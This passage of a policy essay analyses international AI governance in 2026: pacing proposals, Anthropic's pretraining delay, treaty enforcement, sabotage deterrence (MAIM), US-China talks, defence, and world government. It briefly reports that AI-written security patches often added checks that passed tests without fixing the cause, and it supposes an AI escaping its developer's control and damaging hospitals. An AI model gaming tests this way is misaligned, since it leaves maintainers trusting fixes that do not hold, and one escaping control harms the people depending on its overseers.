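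They also concede that a government could abuse an agreement that concentrates AI infrastructure and tracks researchers. They answer that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence to obey its owners, but it is weaker coming from researchers who want a halt mainly because they think superintelligence probably won't obey them.

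### Slower development under national law

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter proposes no limit on training. Much like Barnett, its signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down, but they leave the decision whether to do so for later.

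Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in November, though he opposes a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the premise that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the five principles that Amodei wants in American law, which include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as an employee. The government could also block training that it judged too risky.

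The most original part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. A company with a new model much stronger than its last would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it for this work. This would limit the company to at most about four to six such generations a year, however good AI became at building AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

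| Proposal | Whom it would bind | What it would limit | Who would respond to a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then every other country | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research towards superintelligence | The other members |
| Employees' letter | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| Amodei's plan | Frontier developers under American law | Risky training, and the use of much stronger models to build their successors for 60 to 90 days | The American government |
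| Anthropic's own rule | Anthropic | The use of new frontier models for research on better ones for 14 days | Anthropic |

National law would be much easier to enforce than the draft treaty, since a government can fine a company, search its offices or close it. But American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each wait set American companies back by its full length and Chinese companies did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to six waits. Strict export controls on chips, which Amodei has long supported, might extend the lead, but the plan eventually needs China to slow down too.

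Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," a term for rules that serve an industry's established companies instead of the public. Audits and resident evaluators cost a small developer a larger share of its budget than Anthropic, and delays benefit whichever developer is ahead. Parekh mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company.

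Amodei's answer is to regulate only the most advanced models. Lawfare, discussing an earlier essay, reports that he repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller companies that are not developing such models. The waiting period would also fall on whichever company has just made the biggest advance, so a leader that only aimed to stay ahead would be unlikely to want it. This answers much of the charge, but a challenger would still meet the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Congress could reduce that problem by having the government pay for the evaluators. A company's selfish reasons for supporting a rule also don't show that the rule is bad. The big chemical companies, for example, had substitutes to sell when they came to support the Montreal Protocol.

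The plan's prospects depend on the US government. Republicans did badly in the November midterm elections, but a bill still needs either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress.

### What one company's delay buys

Anthropic has also slowed its own development without a law requiring it. It postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees are moving to safety work.

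Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, modelled how the delay would affect the whole field in a reply published in December. Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 6 percent of the time Anthropic gave up.

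Most of that gap is unsurprising. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, so it will not be a full six weeks behind when it resumes. When a dangerous ability first appears also depends on the fastest developer. A 42-day delay at Anthropic postpones that date by 15 days if Anthropic would have been first by 15 days, and not at all if another company would have been first.

Six weeks of delay spent securing a model may keep thieves from copying it, which would matter more than gaining a few days. The delay is also slightly better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to stop than a speech would be, because Anthropic gave something up for it. In a stag hunt, where each side holds back only if it expects the other to, such evidence can help. But rivals would need to see much more of it, and to have some assurance that Anthropic would not use their restraint to catch up.

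### Enforcing a limit against a great power

Punishing a violation takes four steps. Somebody has to detect it, establish who was responsible, decide to act, and impose a penalty that hurts. Let *d*, *a* and *c* be the chances that each of the first three steps succeeds, given that the steps before it did. If cheating is worth *G* to a government and the penalty would cost it *L*, the threat is enough when

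*d* × *a* × *c* × *L* ≥ *G*.

Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of detecting a forbidden training run and an 80 percent chance of proving who ordered it, but the other members have only a 30 percent chance of agreeing to act. To deter the run, the penalty then has to be at least 5.2 times the gain. Inspection equipment that made detection certain would lower that figure only to 4.2, whereas doubling the chance that members agree to act would lower it to 2.6.

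Inspection methods work best at detecting large training runs in known buildings. A great power also has more places to hide a project than a small country, and is better able to mislead foreign spies.

Finding the chips may not reveal who is using them. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, so a forbidden training run might take place in a third country on American chips. A government could also claim that a company had acted without permission. This excuse shouldn't matter in a strict agreement, because each member would be responsible for everything on its territory, but it gives governments that are reluctant to act a reason to wait.

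**Decision.** In the draft's executive council, a country accused of a violation would at first be one of only two judges. The United Nations Security Council has the same defect, because its permanent members can veto action against themselves. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran got around the veto by making UN sanctions return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. An automatic penalty removes the need for a vote, but each country still decides whether to apply it.

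**Punishment.** Sanctions have a mixed record even against weaker countries. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases between 1914 and 1990. In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reexamined those 40 and accepted only five. Both counts probably understate the value of sanctions, because they leave out cases where the threat alone was enough. The record against great powers is poor. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022, but Russia was still fighting in Ukraine more than four years later.

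China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce in which China suspended those controls and the United States suspended an expansion of its own export restrictions. Either country could therefore punish the other for breaking an AI agreement, but doing so would noticeably hurt its own companies and voters.

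Chip controls look like the most fitting penalty, since they take away the means of breaking the rules again. The United States already uses them. In November, according to AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of them while they tried to build their own. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had tightened the controls again by extending them to overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent.

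These controls may slow China down, but they are a weak way to enforce an agreement. A threat works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving well. If Washington plans to withhold its best chips whatever Beijing does, Beijing loses nothing more by cheating. To turn the controls into an enforcement tool, the United States would have to offer China better chips, in monitored data centres, for as long as it complied. Political support for this would be very hard to win in Washington, and the offer will be worth less as China's own chips improve.

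### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, relies on the threat of sabotage, which a state can make without anyone else's agreement. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would want to stop it because the rival might either succeed and dominate everyone or lose control of what it had built. The attacker could begin with spying and covert hacking to disrupt the training, go on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expects this, none will try to race to dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

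The threat has to be conditional on something that both sides can recognize. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves by degrees. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the chance that a rival's project will lead to permanent dominance, *s* the chance that sabotage would prevent this, *L* the loss if it happens and *C* the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

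*p* > *C*/(*sL*).

If *C* is a tenth of *L* and sabotage works half the time, the government attacks once *p* passes 20 percent. The danger is that the two sides will estimate *p* differently. Engineers on the project may know it is going badly and estimate *p* at 5 percent, so their government expects no attack. Foreign analysts who can see only an enormous building and its power lines may estimate it at 30 percent.

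Hendrycks and his co-authors consider fully automated AI research especially dangerous. They propose that states specify which projects are acceptable and use AI-assisted inspections to distinguish them from others. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need an earlier line that is easier to observe. Defenders of MAIM can answer that nuclear deterrence has also involved ambiguity. NATO never said exactly which Soviet attack would bring a nuclear reply, and the doubt encouraged caution. But NATO could see tanks crossing a border, whereas satellite images might show no change when a company's models take over its research.

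Escalation is the more serious worry. Mutual assured destruction requires no action as long as nobody attacks, but MAIM might require a government to strike first, on uncertain intelligence, at a valuable site on the territory of a nuclear power. To reduce this risk, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree on the steps of the escalation ladder in advance, start with hacking that kills no one, and build data centres far from cities. Another possible defence of MAIM is that a government facing permanent subordination might attack anyway, with or without a doctrine. That is plausible and a good reason to discuss the subject with Beijing, but it gives little reason for confidence that the attacks would stop at the lower steps.

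Sabotage may not work for long, either. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months. A company whose training run fails can restart from its last saved copy, so hackers who only corrupt the software might delay it by a few days each time. Better security, which Anthropic is spending its six weeks on, keeps out both thieves and saboteurs. If hacking stopped working, a government would have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

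The draft treaty and MAIM both ultimately depend on countries being willing to disable a project by force. Unlike MAIM, the treaty would set a numerical limit and have inspectors report when someone had crossed it. But it would still need the threat of retaliation that MAIM emphasizes, because that threat might be all that kept the treaty's two most important members from leaving.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

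Neither the US nor China is close to adopting any of this. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Ifeng, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to open a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official accounts. The White House used "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said that both sides had adopted the term, but the Chinese version uses "AI."

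The September US-China agreement does not limit what anyone may build. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The next exchange was due in November. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said it would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. It is unclear whether the exchange took place, because neither AsiaOne's report nor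 Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) mentions a separate session of the dialogue. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

The United States accepts dialogue about AI but opposes global governance of it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he again opposed global rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

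China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and says it is willing to keep talking to Washington, its foreign ministry told reporters in September (Xinhua). In November, when asked about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, China objected to what it called closed and exclusive circles (China News Service, 2026). Beijing sounds more willing than Washington to accept limits, partly because China is behind in AI and gives up less by calling for rules. It also has not had to show which rules it would let foreign inspectors check.

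The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge," but Trump's term ends in January 2029. The new dialogue on AI grew out of the trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

### Would it take a crisis?

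Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, has published an argument that only a crisis will make coordination on AI possible. This is plausible given how little the two governments have agreed to so far, and crises have led to coordination before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led within a year to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. India's nuclear test in 1974 prompted the main exporters of nuclear equipment, including the Soviet Union, to begin coordinating their controls.

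Governments can agree to limits without a crisis. They banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in a war. A crisis also isn't enough by itself. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but countries took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement, and did so without the United States.

Some shocks speed up an arms race. Five months after the Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The test did not persuade Washington to reopen talks on international control, because it was a rival's success and not, like Chernobyl, an accident that frightened both sides. By the same logic, an AI system that escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in both the United States and China might bring the two governments together. A Chinese model that broke into the Pentagon's computers would be more likely to speed up the race, even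 if nobody in Beijing had ordered the attack.

Waiting for a crisis also assumes that the world will survive the first one in a condition to learn from it, and Bostrom's argument about late warnings is a reason to doubt this. The precedents support preparation better than waiting. Diplomats finished the Chernobyl convention in five months partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting accidents the year before. Scher and colleagues give the same reason for drafting a treaty that no government wants yet.

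The incident channel is the obvious place to begin because neither country would have to give up any capability. The Chernobyl convention specifies what a government must report about an accident, including its time, place and nature. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen summit, neither government had publicly said who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

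## Defence, dominance and world government as alternatives

If the great powers never agree on limits, or if one country refuses to accept them, people can still make a catastrophe less likely by building defences, which don't need a rival's consent. Alternatively, one country, a world government or the operators of a system that watches the whole population could gain enough power to impose restraint on everyone else.

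### Building protection first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that protect against them. Bostrom, who proposed the principle, thinks it makes sense even if every possible invention will arrive eventually, because people are safer if the protection arrives first. He would speed up outbreak monitoring, air filters and tools for detecting secret weapons programmes. He also argues that scientists who work on a dangerous discovery make it happen sooner, even if, as they sometimes say, someone else would make it anyway. In his view, even a month can matter if the world runs a serious risk every month until its defences are ready.

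A single laboratory or charity can start protective research without waiting for a treaty, but it has to guess correctly which research is protective. The essay that argued that dangerous inventions usually have antidotes gives the example of cheaper vaccine production, which may also make pathogens easier to produce. Bans can also restrain the wrong people. A ban on laser enrichment of uranium would stop companies that make reactor fuel, but not North Korea. The essay therefore argues for funding protective research over banning dangerous research, because a badly chosen ban might block an antidote, whereas a bad grant only wastes money. That is sensible for most technologies, but not for a simple recipe for mass destruction, which nobody could withdraw after publication.

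The essay also favours speeding up research in general, to shorten the time between a weapon and its antidote. Suppose an antidote comes ten years after the weapon and takes another three to reach everyone. Doubling the pace of research halves the ten years but not the three, so the dangerous period falls from 13 years to 8. But if the weapon has no antidote, faster research only makes the danger start sooner.

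Defence also includes resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call it the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think society can rely only on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. A hospital with good backups and staff who can work on paper for a week can survive an attack that exploits a flaw nobody knew about.

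### Software flaws in 2026

Software should be one of the easier things to defend, because a fix takes almost no effort to copy. AI has also become very good at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test in early 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026.

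In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations its Mythos model so that they can find software flaws before attackers do. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a count by the security company VulnCheck. By 2 November the project had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic listed 7,349 in a public ledger. After duplicates and withdrawn reports were removed, 5,276 remained. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed and reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, but had not yet reported the other 193. In the eight weeks to 2 November, the number of possible flaws grew by nearly 12,000 while the number marked fixed rose by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

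The figure of 217 is too low as a measure of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's own dashboard counts 629 flaws that maintainers have published fixes for, and that neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair privately. VulnCheck also sells data on software flaws. But 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws the dashboard lists as reported. At the average rate since April, maintainers would need about four more years to fix the rest, though they may speed up, since many of the reports are recent.

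The speed of human review limits progress. By October, Anthropic's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws, so the company began sending unchecked reports to maintainers who agreed to take them, which shifted much of the work to those maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine.

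AI can write repairs too, but not always good ones. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom fully repaired a flaw while leaving the rest of the program working as before. Often they blocked only some of the ways to exploit it, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. Six hard cases are weak evidence about ordinary flaws, and developers have since released stronger models, so poor repairs may become less of a problem.

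Defenders also have less time than they used to. A researcher who finds a flaw normally tells the maintainer privately and publishes it later. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces that from January 2027 the company will wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing serious flaws, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. If attackers have a 5 percent chance of finding a given flaw each month, they have a 14 percent chance of finding it within three months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30 percent, the chance within three months rises to 66 percent, compared with 30 percent within one month. The shorter deadline will push maintainers to hurry but also expose users whose maintainers can't keep up.

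Cyber defence has not collapsed. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. But defenders have fallen behind even though software is relatively easy to repair, which is a bad sign for fields where repairs are harder.

### Outbreaks and vaccines

Defence against a pathogen starts with detecting it. Hospitals can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in sewage. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak nine days earlier means an eighth as many people are infected when the response begins.

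Covid-19 showed how much of the delay comes after the invention. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020. Regulators first authorized a fully tested vaccine that December, and at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimate that the vaccines still prevented about 14 million Covid deaths in their first year of use.

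After Covid-19, health organizations set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. An outbreak that doubled every three days could reach nearly everyone by then. If masks, clean air and distancing slowed the doubling time to 20 days, infections would grow about 32-fold in the same period. Air filters and good masks are especially valuable because they work against almost any airborne pathogen, including new ones, so governments can buy them in advance. An attacker could still release several pathogens at once, or design one to escape existing vaccines.

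Defence looks most promising against germs and ordinary hacking, provided governments pay for it before an attack. It offers much less against a large nuclear attack. A hostile superintelligence might be even harder to defend against, because it could look for weaknesses people had overlooked.

### Dominance by one power

A country far enough ahead of all the others could order them to stop dangerous work. Bostrom notes that one superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone else would be enough to stabilize a vulnerable world. This could be much faster than negotiation. The dominant power could end a race between states and make every government police its laboratories. But its lead would have to be large and lasting, and its leaders would have to use their power for everyone's safety.

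The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this was not enough to dictate terms to a country as large as the Soviet Union. Bertrand Russell, who later wrote a manifesto against nuclear war, argued in those years that Washington should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of nuclear weapons. Washington didn't try; it had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and Soviet troops could have invaded Western Europe.

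It did not discourage competition either. In June 1945 James Franck, Leo Szilard and five other scientists on the American bomb project warned that a nuclear arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first bomb was used. Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. Spies helped it, but Bostrom cites a historian who judged that without them it would have succeeded no more than a year or two later.

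Dominance provokes a race because of what the loser would lose. Let *V* be the value a government puts on its independence, *U* the value of living under its rival's control, *c* the cost of racing and *x* the chance that racing preserves its independence. Racing is worthwhile if

*x* > *c*/(*V* − *U*).

If *V* is 100, *U* is 20 and *c* is 20, a government should race if it has more than a 25 percent chance of keeping up. If the rival's control would be more complete, *U* is lower and a smaller chance justifies racing. A promise of good treatment that raised *U* to 60 would double the required chance to 50 percent, but such a promise is hard to believe because no other country could enforce it after one has won. A government that expects to lose also has a reason to sabotage or attack the leader while it still can.

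A coalition may look less threatening than a single country. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei proposed that democracies secure the supply of chips, advance quickly, deny key resources to their adversaries and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that join them. The offer makes losing less painful, and the members could restrain one another. But the Chinese government would still have to accept its rivals deciding what it could build.

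An American attempt at dominance could make China race harder, unless China is already racing as hard as it can, and the public evidence for that is weak. Some Americans want only a modest lead, so that the United States can slow down for safety. But to Beijing, preparations for such a lead would look much the same as preparations for permanent dominance.

### World government

A world government would have the same power to stop a race but could, in principle, represent everyone. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses the broader term "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. It might be a democracy, a dictatorship or a dominant AI.

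Many atomic scientists thought their invention had made something like world government necessary. Albert Einstein, in an article for *The Atlantic* in November 1945, wanted the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to found a world government and place their armed forces under it. He feared it might become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. Two years later, four leading Soviet scientists replied in an open letter that such a government would be a cover for American supremacy. A weaker rival may see a proposal for world government as a bid for dominance, and the Soviet Union had rejected the Baruch Plan for similar reasons.

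If the great powers did consent, a world government could settle the conflicts that make states arm. Bostrom suggests that it could dismantle every nuclear weapon and send inspectors wherever necessary, or keep an arsenal of its own in case someone secretly rebuilt theirs. But an arsenal that no one could match would be a strong incentive to take over the government. A world government also might not end war, since some of the deadliest wars in history have been civil wars.

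In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney looks for an arrangement between anarchy and a world state. He agrees with the atomic scientists that nuclear weapons have made anarchy among states intolerably dangerous. But he thinks people also need protection from their rulers, so he favours what he calls "negarchy", in which the members of a union restrain one another and nobody stands above them all. His main example is the United States before 1861. The states kept their own militias, and the Constitution divided power so that neither a single state nor the central government could easily dominate. Applied to nuclear weapons, negarchy would bind all the states that have them to mutual limits, without creating a world army.

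Deudney's proposal addresses the fear of tyranny better than Einstein's does, but it doesn't remove the difficulties of arms control. Members would still have to inspect one another, which can expose their secrets. The American union also broke down in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, even though its members began with a common language and a recent victory. A similar breakdown among nuclear powers could cause the catastrophe Deudney's union is meant to prevent.

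### Watching everyone

Even a world at peace might contain a few people who want to start a pandemic. Bostrom describes an extreme way to stop them, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that recorded constantly. AI would examine the recordings as they came in and send anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. The software would blur intimate images and hide names and faces unless an investigation needed them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse such a system.

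Bostrom writes that if the surveillance system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. He doesn't claim that it would cost $140. For today's 8.3 billion people, that price comes to $1.16 trillion a year, just under 1 percent of a world GDP of roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. When he published the claim in 2019, there were 7.7 billion people and GDP was about $88 trillion, so the share would have been 1.2 percent, or below 1 percent if GDP is adjusted for the lower prices in poorer countries. Either way, the cost would be well below world military spending.

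Accuracy would be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,300 people, is preparing an attack. A system that caught 99.9 percent of them would miss eight, which is too many if a single release could kill billions. To have a 99 percent chance of catching all of them, it could miss no more than about one plotter in 800,000. If it also flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would raise 8.3 million false alarms, or about a thousand for every real plotter. Officers could clear most of these people after a closer look, but they might clear some plotters too. Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

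The system would work best against attacks that require visible preparation, if it covered every country and was running before the dangerous discovery. It would not stop a government from starting a war or building an unsafe AI.

Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of abuse by requiring several independent bodies to approve any access to the recordings. If a would-be dictator had a 10 percent chance of capturing each of five bodies, and these chances were independent, the chance of capturing all five would be one in 100,000. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because someone who controlled two of the bodies could use them to blackmail the rest. Requiring every body's approval could also block access in an emergency. If each body independently had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing, at least one would refuse 41 percent of the time.

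### Tyranny as the catastrophe

Dominance, world government and total surveillance all give some group enough power to stop anyone else from causing a catastrophe. That group could cause one itself, and it might be impossible to remove. Past tyrannies ended because dictators died and their successors quarrelled, soldiers refused to shoot, foreign armies invaded, or people could see that life was better elsewhere. A world regime would have no foreign enemies, and AI could replace its soldiers and informers. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5 percent chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He wrote that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

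Bostrom concedes much of this. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and it could let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lived or thought differently. A captured world government might never permit the experiments that would show people a better way to live. He also considers rulers who would kill much of their own population. Today such a ruler risks revolt and economic ruin, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both risks. He adds that the same technology would weaken the motive for killing, since it would already have made the ruler safe and rich.

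The essay on antidotes goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would probably make catastrophe more likely. It mainly objects that Bostrom confuses a government's ability to reduce a danger with its willingness to do so. Governments could already end many harmful subsidies, for example, but they keep them because the beneficiaries are well organized. A world government would care most about staying in power, so it might persecute scapegoats and suppress any invention that threatened its position. It would also want the most dangerous technologies for itself, starting with nuclear weapons and an AI that watched everyone.

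These are good reasons to distrust a world government, but they don't show that it would be more dangerous than the alternative. The essay's historical examples are states that had rivals, and rivalry caused some of their worst behaviour. A government with no foreign enemies would need police more than doomsday weapons. But nobody has observed a state without rivals, so the lack of evidence that one would be dangerous isn't reassuring.

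### Comparing the two risks

Let *r* be the amount by which concentrating power would lower the chance of devastation, and *t* the amount by which it would raise the chance of a permanent tyranny. Let *D* and *T* be how bad those outcomes are. Concentrating power is worthwhile, counting only these two dangers, if

*r* × *D* > *t* × *T*.

If it lowered the chance of devastation by 15 percentage points and raised the chance of tyranny by 5, it would be worthwhile as long as devastation was at least a third as bad as tyranny. With the numbers reversed, devastation would have to be at least three times as bad. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these estimates, and people who disagree about surveillance or world government often have different values of *r* and *t* in mind but don't state them.

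One argument against concentrating power is that the result could be permanent, whereas a world of many states can usually still unite later. A permanent tyranny might well be worse than devastation in Bostrom's sense, which could leave billions of survivors to rebuild. Human extinction, however, would be just as permanent as the tyranny.

But refusing to concentrate power doesn't prevent tyranny. Cameras and AI are getting cheaper with or without a world government, and a frightened government could build a brutal surveillance system in the weeks after an attack. Bostrom argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. If he is right, *t* could even be negative.

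The comparison is least favourable to dominance in AI. If an attempt to dominate provokes a race, *r* may be negative, because racing developers take more risks. The winner would also gain the concentrated power that makes tyranny possible, so the attempt could make both dangers worse. A world government created by consent would avoid the race but would need more trust than any of the agreements it would replace.

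Bostrom and his critic are closer in practice than their arguments suggest. The critic accepts that moderate international policing of the most dangerous technologies could reduce the risk without a world state, and Bostrom would also start with modest measures. They disagree about what to do if those measures aren't enough. Bostrom warns that such measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps only for a time, while his critic would rather trust free societies to find ways to counter new dangers.
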